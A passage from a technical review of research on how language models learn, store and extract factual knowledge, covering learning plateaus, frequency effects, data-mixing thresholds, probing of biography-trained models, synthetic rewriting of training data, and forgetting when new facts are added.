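where the sum runs over the tokens $z$ in the sequence, $q(z)$ is the attention to a token, and $V(a,z)$ is how strongly that token supports the answer. Both start close to zero. Because the score multiplies them, the gradient of each is proportional to the current size of the other, so they grow slowly at first and then faster and faster.

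Early in training, weights grow faster for tokens that appear more often. In a table with 16 entities and 4 attributes, "birth city" appears in a quarter of the sequences and "Mara Voss" in a sixteenth. The weights for attributes therefore grow first, while those for entities stay close to zero. Nichani and colleagues prove that, if there are many more entities than attributes, the model goes through a stage where it predicts the answer from the attribute alone. They also prove that training eventually brings the loss to zero.

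Their experiment used a table of this size with 8 possible answers per attribute. The loss started at log 32 ≈ 3.5, the loss from guessing uniformly among all 32 answers. It fell to a plateau at log 8 ≈ 2.1, the loss from guessing uniformly among the 8 answers to the right attribute, and then to zero. The theorem requires at least 128 entities for such a table, so the plateau also appears well outside the proof's conditions. A head with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings went through a similar intermediate stage.

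This analysis further weakens the case for the statistical explanation. In the simplified model, an entity's weights grow at a rate roughly proportional to how often it appears, so doubling the number of entities should about double the length of the plateau. The optimisation explanation therefore also predicts a plateau that grows linearly with the number of entities.

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why attention ends up on names. In its one-layer model, a token receives less attention when its answers are spread more evenly over many possibilities. "Voss" therefore gets more attention than "native of", because it goes with only a few values while "native of" goes with hundreds of cities. In trained one-layer models, the correlation between a token's attention and this spread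 was stronger than −0.8. But the derivation assumes that attention changes much more slowly than the weights that link tokens to answers, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that the attention forms first. The derivation therefore explains the final attention pattern better than its timing.

### When some people appear more often than others

Real text mentions a few people constantly and most people hardly ever. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues ranked their invented people and drew the person of rank $i$ with probability

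$$p_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With α = 0 everyone is equally likely. With α = 1 the probability is inversely proportional to rank, a pattern known as Zipf's law that roughly describes how often words occur in English. For 64,000 people and a run of the default length, the formula gives these expected numbers of exposures:

| α | Most frequent person | Person in the middle | Least frequent person |
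|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 0.7 | about 23,000 | 16 | 10 |
| 1 | about 176,000 | 5 to 6 | 3 |

Uneven data shortens the plateau because the attention pattern the model has to learn is the same for everyone. It can learn from a small number of frequent people to look at the name, then use that pattern for all the others, so the length of the plateau depends on the most frequent people. In the third phase, the model has to learn each person's facts separately. The speed of this phase depends on the rarest people, who account for most of the remaining loss by the end of training.

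The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of the number of people. It was longer at higher values of α, which Zucchet and colleagues attribute to overfitting. At α = 1, one person out of 64,000 accounts for almost 9% of all biographies, so the model can lower its loss considerably by learning about a handful of people without learning a procedure that works for the rest. Giving a small group of people a fixed higher frequency helped about as much as a power law.

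The α that gives the model the most knowledge depends on how much of the training the plateau takes up. With many people or a short run, the plateau would take up much of the training. A more uneven distribution then works better because it shortens the plateau, even though the model learns less about rare people. In a long run with few people, a more even distribution works better.

Changing the distribution during training avoids most of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a subset of the people, then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, it got 95% of the values right. To check whether training on fewer people would do as well, they trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout. It got 97.7% of their values right, which is equivalent to 63% of the values for all 128,000. The advantage of the two-stage schedule therefore comes from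 the order, although the researchers tried only a coarse selection of subset sizes and durations.

The model trained on 83,000 people needed about 25 exposures per person, far fewer than the 1,000 that models needed to reach 2 bits per parameter. Most of its capacity was unused, since these people's attributes amount to only about 0.1 bits per parameter. The number of exposures a fact needs thus depends on how full the model is and on whether it has already learned the attention patterns for looking facts up.

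### Junk text and source tags

In all these runs, every training text was a useful biography. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested training on mostly useless text. One token in eight came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn, and the other seven from biographies of 100 million other invented people. The average person in this junk appeared at most once or twice, too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The useful biographies still got 100 exposures, so training took eight times as long as without junk.

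The capacity ratio for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, but more training recovered most of the loss. Compared with a model that had 100 exposures and no junk, the ratio was 3 times lower after 300 exposures, 1.5 times lower after 600 and 1.3 times lower after 1,000.

Two variations show that the loss of useful facts doesn't depend only on the amount of other text. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it caused no loss. The model can learn such a small group quickly, after which those biographies produce little error. In the other variation, a special token at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and after 300 exposures the model matched the one trained for 100 exposures without junk.

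In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the model had to learn from the data alone that only biographies with the token repeat. Without the token, the two kinds of biography look alike, and the model can identify a useful one only by recognising the person. Most names in the training data belong to people the model will never learn about, so the safest prediction for an unfamiliar name is the overall distribution of values. The token lets the model treat useful names differently from the start, which probably explains most of the benefit.

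Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, and suggest adding the source to all pretraining text. In their experiment the token separates useful text from useless text perfectly, which no real web address does, so the size of the benefit in real pretraining could be quite different.

### Thresholds when facts compete with web text

Real web text can prevent a model from learning facts, whereas junk biographies only slow the learning. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of invented people into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, and trained models with the Pythia architecture from scratch. They varied the model size and the *mixing ratio* $r$, the share of biographies in the training text.

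A model with 70 million parameters, trained on biographies of 320,000 people mixed with other text, learned almost nothing about them when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text. Above 30%, its accuracy rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, had near-zero accuracy when biographies made up 30% of the text or less, but 80% accuracy when they made up 40%. Accuracy also jumped when the researchers kept the share of biographies fixed and increased the model size. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also had a threshold in the share of biographies.

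Gu and colleagues tested whether models below the threshold just needed more training. They trained the smaller model at a ratio of 20% for 512 billion tokens, which gave each biography about 3,000 exposures, but accuracy remained near zero. They also measured how many steps a model needed to reach a given accuracy. For ratios above 40%, the number of steps grew in proportion to $1/r$, as it would if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower ratios it grew much faster, possibly faster than exponentially.

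This rules out a plateau of the usual length, since Zucchet and colleagues' models learned nearly everything from 25 exposures. It also rules out a simple lack of space. If each person takes up about as many bits as in bioS, the table of 320,000 people contains roughly 15 million bits, and such a model can store several times that much.

Gu and colleagues' explanation is that facts and web text compete for the model's capacity. They treat a fully trained model as one that minimizes its total loss with a fixed number of bits, so each bit goes where it lowers the loss most.

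For biographies, every bit is worth the same, because all the facts are independent and equally common. Storing one more bit lowers the average loss by $r\,p$, where $p$ is how often a given fact comes up within the biographies. For web text, the first bits are worth the most, since they go to common words and basic grammar, and later bits go to ever rarer patterns. If the loss on web text falls with capacity $M$ as $A\,M^{-\beta}$, apart from a constant, then one more bit lowers it by $A\beta M^{-\beta-1}$. A model begins to learn the facts only when

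$$r\,p \;>\; (1-r)\,A\beta M^{-\beta-1}$$

Suppose, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, that a table of facts takes 50 million bits and each million bits stored from it lowers the total loss by 1 unit. For web text, after $M$ million bits the next million lowers the loss by $1{,}000/M^{1.5}$ units. This gain drops to 1 unit at $M = 100$, the break-even point, so the first 100 million bits go to web text and the next 50 million to facts. In the last row, biographies are common enough to make each fact twice as valuable relative to web text, which lowers the break-even point to 63 million bits.

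| Model capacity (million bits) | Used for web text | Used for facts | Share of the table learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 120 | 100 | 20 | 40% |
| 150 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| 80, facts worth twice as much | 63 | 17 | 34% |

The model with 100 million bits of capacity could store the table twice, but it learns none of it, while a model 1.5 times as large learns all of it. Longer training doesn't help the smaller model, because it would have to give up something more valuable on web text to store the facts.

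This also suggests why junk biographies have a milder effect. A model would gain almost nothing by learning them, so they aren't a better use of its capacity than the useful facts. They do make the useful facts harder to pick out, but more training reduces that problem.

The theory predicts that discarding some facts can increase the number learned, because each remaining fact then appears more often. Gu and colleagues confirmed this with the 410-million-parameter model, using a mixing ratio at which it had learned almost nothing about 1.28 million people. When they kept only a quarter of the people, the model answered 23.5% of the questions about the full population, close to the maximum possible. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to almost 40%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

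The theory also predicts that the minimum frequency a fact needs to be learned is proportional to $M^{-(\beta+1)}$, so larger models can learn rarer facts. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the measured exponent was 1.15, compared with 1.28 predicted from the models' loss on web text. The two are reasonably close, given that the theory assumes perfect training and ignores how a transformer works.

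### Rare facts in real pretraining

Researchers have directly observed the effect of frequency in real models, but they have mostly inferred plateaus and thresholds. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) estimated each fact's frequency by counting the relevant documents in the training text, and found that models often fail on facts with few of them. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) inserted invented facts into the pretraining data of a large model. According to Zucchet and colleagues' summary, each exposure raised the probability of the fact a little, and the gain gradually faded until the next exposure.

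That pattern could produce a frequency threshold even if facts don't compete for capacity. If a model forgets more of a fact between exposures than it learns from each one, it never learns the fact, however long training lasts, though it does learn facts that appear slightly more often. A model that fails on rare facts might be limited by this forgetting or by competition for capacity, and we can't tell which from its final accuracy alone.

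*LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) measured exposure more carefully than earlier studies. It labelled the entities in all of English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions such as "the team", and pretrained models with 170 million to 1 billion parameters on the text. The number of text chunks that mentioned both the entity and the answer was the best predictor of whether a model could answer a question, better than the popularity of the Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such chunks but hardly any better on rarer ones. This would be expected if all of these models were too small for the rare facts, although the study didn't test for a threshold.

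Other results from the same models look less like a sharp cutoff. Gottesman and colleagues compared checkpoints 20,000 steps apart. Between checkpoints, the largest model learned 8% of the facts that appeared only 1 to 10 times and forgot 5.2% of those that appeared more than 1,000 times. Some correct answers about the rare facts may be guesses, since a name can suggest a person's country or religion. But the model also forgot frequent facts, which shows that frequency alone doesn't determine what it knows. It was also more likely to answer correctly about these frequent facts if the text named both the entity and the answer explicitly.

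Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, followed OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, through 400,000 training steps. They tested 1,197 facts in 12 languages and, for each fact, counted the documents that contained both the entity and the value. The correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was weak after 10,000 steps, but it was 0.95 after 30,000 steps and 0.93 at the end.

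The cutoff that best separated recalled facts from the rest was 108 documents for English, and it classified 82% of the facts correctly. Always predicting recall would have done nearly as well, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts. The best cutoffs for other languages ranged from 12 documents for Spanish to 3,485 for Arabic. A best cutoff exists even if the probability of recall rises smoothly with frequency, so finding one doesn't show that recall has a threshold.

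The same limitation applies to Gu and colleagues' evidence from real models. They tested models on questions about Wikidata facts and used Wikipedia page views to estimate how common each fact is. For each model in the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families, they found the popularity above which it answered at least 60% of the questions correctly. This threshold fell with model size roughly as a power law, as the theory predicts. But they chose the 60% cutoff themselves, and the result doesn't show a jump from knowing none of the facts to knowing nearly all of them. They acknowledge that facts in a real dataset vary in difficulty and have different thresholds, so the overall accuracy curve may look smooth even if each fact has a sharp threshold.

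Their experiments with real biographies are more direct. They continued training a 410-million-parameter model on general text, replacing 10% of it with Wikipedia biographies of 275,000 people and paraphrases of those biographies. Discarding half of the people quadrupled the number of facts the model learned. In another run, they kept everyone and added short entries giving only name, birth date and occupation, and the number rose as much as twentyfold. These are real facts in varied prose, although the researchers still controlled the mix of training text.

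*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) also examines continued training. It finds that how often an entity appeared in the original pretraining data best predicts whether a model learns updated facts about it. For rare entities, the gains were small and brief, and the models never learned the facts about some of them.

Plateaus are harder to find in real training. Liu and colleagues saw recall of English facts rise quickly to about 80% within 50,000 steps, then barely improve. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) describes a late rise in accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, after the models had learned statistics that span longer stretches of text. That rise could reflect a delay like the one in the small models or a better understanding of the questions. Neither result shows a loss that stays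 at the no-knowledge baseline, and nobody can calculate that baseline for ordinary text. An early plateau would also be easy to miss. OLMo's first checkpoint came after 1,000 steps, when it had processed about 4 billion tokens, several times as many as the whole run with 64,000 invented people. Facts in real text also differ in frequency, so the model would start learning them at different times.

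The clearest sequence of phases in real checkpoints comes from a related task. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. For each checkpoint, they tested how well three features predicted the model's choices: how often each entity had appeared in its training data, which entity came first in the question, and the true values. Small models trained on web text with some added comparisons first chose the more frequent entity, then the one in a fixed position, and finally the correct one. With too few added comparisons, they never reached the phase of choosing correctly.

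The OLMo-2 models, which were trained on natural text alone, went through the phases in the same order. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never got past choosing by position. The 13-billion-parameter model began to answer correctly after about 1,000 billion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. At the first checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller value, where the more frequent entity is usually wrong.

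As in the invented tables, these models rely on general statistics before they use facts about particular entities, and a model that is too small never starts using the facts. But these models learned faster when entities were evenly distributed, whereas Zucchet and colleagues found that some unevenness shortens the plateau. This could be because popularity offers a misleading shortcut for comparing entities but no shortcut for recalling a random birth city. A model might also store the areas of France and Brazil long before it can compare them, so the late final phase doesn't show when it learned the two facts.

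## From memorised text to answers to new questions

A model can predict every value in a biography and still fail to answer when asked where Mara Voss was born. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well models answer such questions by fine-tuning a pretrained model on six questions about each person in one half of bioS, then asking it the same questions about each person in the other half. They counted only exact matches as correct.

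With one fixed biography per person, the model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. It had learned the biographies, since it predicted the first token of each value with over 99% accuracy, and it could answer nearly all the questions used in fine-tuning. On the test questions, accuracy was 33% for birth dates, which always came right after the name in the text. It averaged about 5% for the other five attributes, compared with about 3% for always giving the most common answer. With five biographies per person that differed in wording and sentence order, overall accuracy rose to 96.6%.

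A bigger model and more training barely changed the low score. Allen-Zhu and Li used a model with 682 million parameters, nearly 7,000 per person, and trained it on each biography 1,350 times. They also tried many settings of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. LoRA helped only slightly, so the failure can't be mainly due to fine-tuning overwriting the biographies.

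### Where a probe can find the employer

To find out what the varied biographies change, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the pretrained model, except for a very small adjustment to the embeddings, and trained a probe on the vectors from its last layer. The probe is trained to predict all six attributes from the vector just before each of the six values in a biography. If it can predict the employer before any value has appeared, the model must have retrieved the employer from the name.

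| Biographies per person | Test questions answered | Employer predicted before any value appears |
|---|---|---|
| One, standard order | 9.7% | about 1.5% (chance) |
| One, random order | 4.4% | 21% |
| Five wordings, standard order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Same sentences in five orders | 70% | 97% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The middle column averages all six attributes, while the last covers only the first token of the employer, so the two needn't move together.

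With one biography per person in standard order, the probe's accuracy stayed close to chance until the position right before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100%. By then the model has processed the person's birth date, birth city, university and major, which together identify one person about as well as a name does. It can therefore store "born on this date in Princeton, studied this subject at that university, works at Halden Shipping" without linking the employer to "Mara Voss". This is enough to predict the biography, so the training loss does not penalise it, but the model cannot use it to answer a question that contains only the name.

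Shuffling breaks this pattern because the employer sometimes comes first, with only the name before it. Replacing the pronouns with the full name also breaks it. For biographies with two wordings in standard order, this change raised the rate at which the probe identified the employer from the start of the biography from 3% to 99.6%.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation more directly in another variant, where they shuffled the sentences in each biography but kept three pairs in a fixed order: birth date before birth city, university before major, and employer before work city. The probe then predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared. The model had linked the birth city partly to the birth date, even though the biographies varied somewhat.

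They also gave the model only a person's name and trained a probe to predict the attributes from that. Across all the versions of the data, the probe's accuracy closely tracked the accuracy on test questions. This shows that the failure isn't specific to the question format, but it is a limited explanation of the failure, because the probe and the fine-tuned model both have to get the attributes from the name.

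Models that can use words on both sides of a gap also have the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model to fill in masked words, it could later answer questions about birth dates and majors but did poorly on the other attributes. A masked "Bellevue" is easier to predict from the "WA" beside it than from the person's name, so the model learned to link the city to the state instead of to the person.

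### Variety in other people's biographies

A model can learn to answer questions about people with only one biography each if its pretraining data includes varied biographies of other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a group of 100,000 people with one each. They fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the others. Accuracy rose from 4.4% without celebrities in the pretraining data to 86.8% with them, although the training text about the tested people was the same. With biographies written by Llama in freer prose, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

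Probes on these models showed that the attributes of people with one biography had also become easier to read from their names. This is probably because, as with the frequent people in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, once the model has learned from the celebrities to look facts up by name, it can store everyone else's facts the same way.

The celebrity text helps only if it resembles the text about everyone else. When Allen-Zhu and Li replaced it with WikiBook, a collection of ordinary English text, the model's English improved but it still couldn't answer the questions. Real web text describes some people much more than others, often in similar kinds of articles. The celebrity effect could therefore help explain why real models can answer questions about people with little coverage, though nobody has isolated the effect in those models.

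### Putting the questions into pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li also skipped the separate fine-tuning stage and trained a new model on everyone's biographies together with the questions about half of the people. After this *mixed training*, with only one fixed biography per person, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

The model learned in an unusual order. It first learned to answer the training questions, and soon afterwards it got better at predicting the same people's biographies. Later it learned the other people's biographies, and finally it could answer questions about them too. To answer the questions, the model has to link values to names, and it then seems to use the same links for the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying for a test from old exam papers. The result depends on training with many questions, which made up 80% of the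 entries. Accuracy improved as their share increased.

The same contrast appears in pretrained language models. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, fine-tuned three models with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 invented people, whose biographies always listed the attributes in the same order. Mixed training beat training on biographies first and questions second by more than 38 percentage points, although the models learned the biographies and the training questions under both methods.

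Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by the vector the model computes shortly before it produces a value. They compared this vector in a biography with the corresponding vector for a question about the same fact. For occupations in the Llama model, the two vectors were similar enough for successful recall in 76% of cases after mixed training, but only 20% after two-stage training. Mixed training also changed the two vectors in similar directions throughout, as expected when a single update has to work for both formats.

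That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks from the percentages, because the researchers measured similarity only along certain directions, which they chose partly to make the vectors differ when recall failed and agree when it succeeded. In a simpler test that avoids this problem, they cut a biography down to the name and the phrase that introduces the occupation. After mixed training, a probe kept 81.6% of the accuracy it had with the full preceding text, compared with 47.8% after two-stage training. The second figure fits Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, since a model that relies on the earlier sentences would do badly without them.

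### What fine-tuning has to connect

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* derives conditions under which fine-tuning on questions about some people lets a model answer questions about others from facts it has already memorised. In the training sentences, one of several interchangeable phrases, such as "was born in", comes between the name and the value. In the questions, a question marker replaces the phrase. The pretrained model has learned to predict the phrase after the name and relies on it to produce the value, so fine-tuning has to teach the model to produce the value without the phrase.

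The first step of fine-tuning mostly changes how the parts of the MLP that represent these phrases respond to the question marker. That change isn't specific to any person, so it also helps with people who weren't in the fine-tuning data. But it has to happen for every phrase in use. If the phrase "hails from" never appeared with anyone in the fine-tuning questions, facts that the model learned only through that phrase may remain inaccessible.

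Let $R$ be the number of interchangeable phrases, $K$ the number used for each person, and $n$ the number of people in the fine-tuning questions. Under the theorem's conditions, the error on the remaining people is at most

$$R\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{nK^2}{2R^2}\right)$$

With 50 phrases and 5,000 people, the bound on the error rate is about 18 for $K = 1$, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. For $K = 5$, the bound is less than one in a billion. Describing each person in several ways helps because each fine-tuning example then covers several phrases. The theorem also gives a range of small $n$ and $K$ in which the model can store facts but not answer questions about them.

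However, the theorem doesn't explain the 9.7% accuracy. With Allen-Zhu and Li's figures of about 50 templates per attribute, 50,000 people in fine-tuning and one biography each, the bound on the error rate would be about 0.2%, yet their model got 90% of the answers wrong. The two results are compatible because the theorem requires idealised conditions, such as embeddings at right angles to one another. The theorem also covers only sentences that contain a single fact, so a model can't predict the employer from the birth date. The model trained on biographies seems to fail mainly because it stores values under the wrong cue, rather than because of the shortage of covered phrases that the theorem describes.

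Which people are used for fine-tuning can matter, as well as how many. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) trained small transformers on bare triples in which some entities were much more frequent than others. They then fine-tuned the models with new question tokens, on either the most frequent or the least frequent entities. Fine-tuning on frequent entities gave about 10% higher accuracy, even though the pretrained model could recall all the facts in their original format.

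Ghosal and colleagues trace the difference to attention. The question token supports answers that are common for that type of question, while the name supports the right answer, and does so more strongly if the model has learned the fact well. Suppose "Mara Voss" favors the right answer, Princeton, over Lyon by 2 points, and "birth city" favors Lyon over Princeton by 1. The model answers correctly as long as the name receives more than a third of the attention. If the model had learned the fact better and the name favored Princeton by 10 points, anything above one eleventh would be enough. They prove for a one-layer model that fine-tuning on poorly learned facts shifts attention toward the question token, because a plausible guess is the quickest way to lower the loss. Fine-tuning on well-learned facts counteracts that shift. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model worse at recalling facts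 even if all the answers it trains on are correct and appeared in its pretraining data.

In Allen-Zhu and Li's celebrity experiment, by contrast, it made almost no difference whether the fine-tuning questions were about celebrities or about people with one biography. This is probably because the biography models saw each person so often, typically hundreds of times. In the simulation by Ghosal and colleagues, the gap shrank with longer pretraining. Most facts appear far less often in web-scale pretraining.

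Ghosal and colleagues found the predicted pattern in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Fine-tuning on the better-known half of a question set beat fine-tuning on the lesser-known half by 7 percentage points on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 6 on PopQA (questions about entities of varying popularity) and 4 on EntityQuestions. The paper with the one-layer proof includes a similar result, in which a small Llama model answered 26.4% of questions about capitals correctly after fine-tuning on often-viewed places and 20.9% after fine-tuning on rarely viewed ones. Well-known and obscure questions can also differ in subject and clarity, so attention may not account for the whole gap.

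### More contexts with the same number of exposures

Five biographies of a person provide more varied text than one, but they differ in several ways at once. *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses an artificial language to separate these differences. Each sequence contains one fact, made up of a source token and a target token, among 48 filler tokens. Ten templates determine where the two fact tokens go and how the filler tokens follow one another. Every fact appears about equally often, but the researchers vary how many of the ten templates it appears in. They then test each fact in the remaining templates.

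All the models eventually recalled the facts in familiar templates. In new templates, recall depended on how the templates differed. If only the filler patterns differed, models could still recall a fact they had seen in a single template, with a slight delay. If the positions differed, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed badly, and more training didn't help. A fixed position apparently gives the model a reliable cue for where to put the target, whatever the surrounding text.

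However, facts that appeared in nine of the ten templates took longer to learn, so after 3,000 training steps an intermediate number of templates worked best. By 16,000 steps, the models trained on the most varied text had caught up. The advice to vary the text as much as possible therefore holds only if training lasts long enough.

The same small transformer learned the general solution from more varied data, so the models trained on little variety had enough capacity to learn it. Behnia and colleagues took the output layer and either the embeddings or the attention patterns from a model trained on varied data and used them in a new model trained on the least varied data. This considerably improved recall in new templates, but transferring the output layer alone did not. Low variety thus prevents training from finding the general solution, even though that solution would fit the data equally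 well.

### One wording in a pretrained model

Models that start from random parameters have to learn what a question is, what a name is and that two phrases can mean the same thing. A pretrained model has learned this already, so it may need far less variety. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence for this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made pretrained models memorise lines such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token that stands for one attribute, in this case "mother". They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about some of the same facts.

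One fact and one question were enough to give the token a meaning. In a test with 100 invented facts about authors, Qwen2.5-1.5B memorised the lines over 20 passes and was then fine-tuned on a single fact with one wording of the question. It correctly answered 76% of questions in wordings that had appeared in neither stage. Fine-tuning on 50 facts with one wording raised this to 98%. More memorisation helped, as the same fine-tuning on 50 facts gave only 35% after three passes instead of 20. The general pattern held in eight models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the new meaning partly carried over to questions in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

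These results contradict the idea that a model must see every fact, or even most facts, in several wordings, but they don't show that prior language alone makes the difference. Each line contains a single fact, so the model can predict "Cody Ross" only from the name and the token. Relying on other attributes ruined extraction from fixed biographies, but the model can't do that here. Fine-tuning then needs to connect a question to a token that already leads to the right answer. When Wu and colleagues left out the token and had the model memorise bare pairs of names, it couldn't generalise.

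The task is easier than the biography task in other ways. Wu and colleagues used 100 facts for each of five attributes, compared with 600,000 facts in bioS. Nearly every entity had just one filled cell, so the model rarely had to choose among several facts about the same person. But unrelated questions rarely produced the stored name, so the model was not simply giving it in answer to every question. Ordinary fine-tuning on natural-language prompts still worked much worse with one wording than with ten.

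Two earlier results also count against language as the main explanation. Training on ordinary English text didn't fix extraction in Allen-Zhu and Li's models, although they were small and may have learned only limited English from it. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues started from fully pretrained models and still found a large gap after training on fixed-order biographies. Starting without language isn't a complete explanation either, because models in *Facts in Stats* could fail on new templates even though each sequence contained only one fact.

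The need for many wordings therefore seems to depend mostly on which cues the training text contains. If a value follows other facts in a fixed order, the model needs varied wordings, or questions mixed into training, to learn to retrieve the value from the name. A pretrained model can learn it with very little variety if only the name and the attribute predict the value. None of these studies trained both kinds of model on both kinds of text with the same facts, which would directly separate the effect of the model from that of the text.

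### From invented biographies to rewritten Wikipedia

FICTIONALQA is closer to real text because its web-style documents about made-up events require a model to extract facts from prose instead of from a few hundred templates. Kirchenbauer and colleagues still found signs of a difference between verbatim and factual memorisation, so the distinction is probably not an artefact of templates. However, such prose makes it harder to control how many ways each fact is worded and what other clues to it the document contains.

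Developers have meanwhile followed the advice and rewritten training text on a large scale. In *AFCS*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 313 million individual facts from 6.7 million Wikipedia articles and to write summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions around them. They then continued pretraining OLMo-3-7B on 20 billion tokens of this text, and its score on PopQA rose from 23.1% to 29.8%. Two methods that rewrite whole passages without first extracting the facts reached 25.7% and 26.4%.

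That comparison doesn't isolate variety, because the methods also differ in which facts they include. In a sample of facts from the source articles, 85% appeared in the AFCS text, compared with 73% and 77% for the other methods. Some variants with the same training budget are more informative:

| Rewritten text | PopQA score |
|---|---|
| One question per fact | 25.7% |
| Up to two questions per fact | 27.0% |
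| More questions per fact, but only half the facts | 24.8% |
| Questions, summaries, paraphrases and continuations | 29.8% |

Since the budget is fixed, a model that trains on one question per fact sees that question more often. A second wording therefore helped more than repetition, by 1.3 points, and the mixture of formats added another 2.8. This is the closest counterpart in real pretraining to the biography experiments, and the effect is in the same direction. It is much smaller than the rise from 9.7% to 96.6%, but the base model had already trained on a lot of varied text, and two questions provide little variety. The summaries and continuations also supply context that the questions lack.

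The gains were largest for less popular entities. For those with 100 to 1,000 page views a month, the score rose from 11.6% to 20.6%, while for those with more than 10,000 it fell slightly. This would be expected if popular facts already appear in enough wordings on the web, but also if the model had seen too little about the obscure ones. It is unclear from the scores whether rewriting made stored facts accessible or taught the model new ones. Wang and colleagues caution that the presence of a fact in the text doesn't prove that the model stores or retrieves it.

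*It's All Training* (2026) goes further by training models from scratch on synthetic text alone. Its dataset, SYNTH, starts from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles and turns each selected passage into about 100 training examples, mostly questions with reasoning and answers. Because questions are in the data from the start, the recipe resembles mixed training. A model with 594 million parameters trained on SYNTH outperformed two otherwise identical models, one trained on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open questions. It did so even though the other two models had received extra training in answering questions.

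Factual recall depends little on written-out reasoning. It fell by only 0.5 points on average when the researchers removed the reasoning from SYNTH. The models could also describe entities when asked "What do you know about", a phrase that doesn't occur in a sample of 5,000 training questions. The largest model declined to answer 67% of the time for entities outside the source articles, compared with 20% for entities in them. Its answers therefore depend on what it learned about an entity and aren't just generic statements that would fit anyone.

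Still, SYNTH changes the wording, the share of questions, the selection of facts and the number of exposures at once. The model trained on Wikipedia had to spread its capacity over far more articles and saw each about 17 times. In both rewriting projects, some of the millions of generated questions will also closely resemble the test questions, a problem that invented tables were meant to remove. A cleaner test would rewrite some articles only as prose, turn others into questions, and ask about the facts in the first group. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with invented people, but neither rewriting project does it with real articles.

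## What happens when new or contradictory facts are added

Every test question so far has been about a person in the training data. For anyone else, a biography model can at best match the no-knowledge baseline. Zucchet and colleagues used this to measure hallucination by generating 16,000 people who weren't in the training data and comparing the model's loss on their attribute values with the baseline. A loss above the baseline means the model is overconfident in wrong values.

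For a birthplace drawn from 800 cities, the baseline loss is log 800 ≈ 6.7. If the model puts half its probability on one arbitrary city and spreads the rest evenly, the average loss rises to about 7.4. If it puts 99% on one city, the average loss is about 11.3.

The loss on strangers rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, as the model began to answer correctly about known people. The model was less confident about strangers, though, giving its top answer a lower probability on average. Confidence therefore gives some indication of whether the model knows a person, but Zucchet and colleagues showed this only for averages over many people.

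The measure covers confident values for people who are absent from the training data. It excludes answers that contradict a text in the prompt, errors learned from false training text, and wrong answers about people the model previously answered questions about correctly, although several of the studies below call this last kind of error "hallucination". A biography model also can't decline to answer, because none of its training text leaves a value blank.

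### How new rows overwrite old ones

Zucchet and colleagues took a model trained on 64,000 people and added rows to the table by fine-tuning it on biographies of new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model had lost much of its knowledge of the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. It lost more when there were more new people. Even where its loss on the original people came close to the baseline, it still got some of their values right.

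*Replay*, which mixes biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning data, reduced the final damage but didn't prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on rare people from the original table caused no such drop, so the problem comes from new people and not from fine-tuning itself. In one test, this fine-tuning raised accuracy on 120,000 rare people from about 50% to almost 70%.

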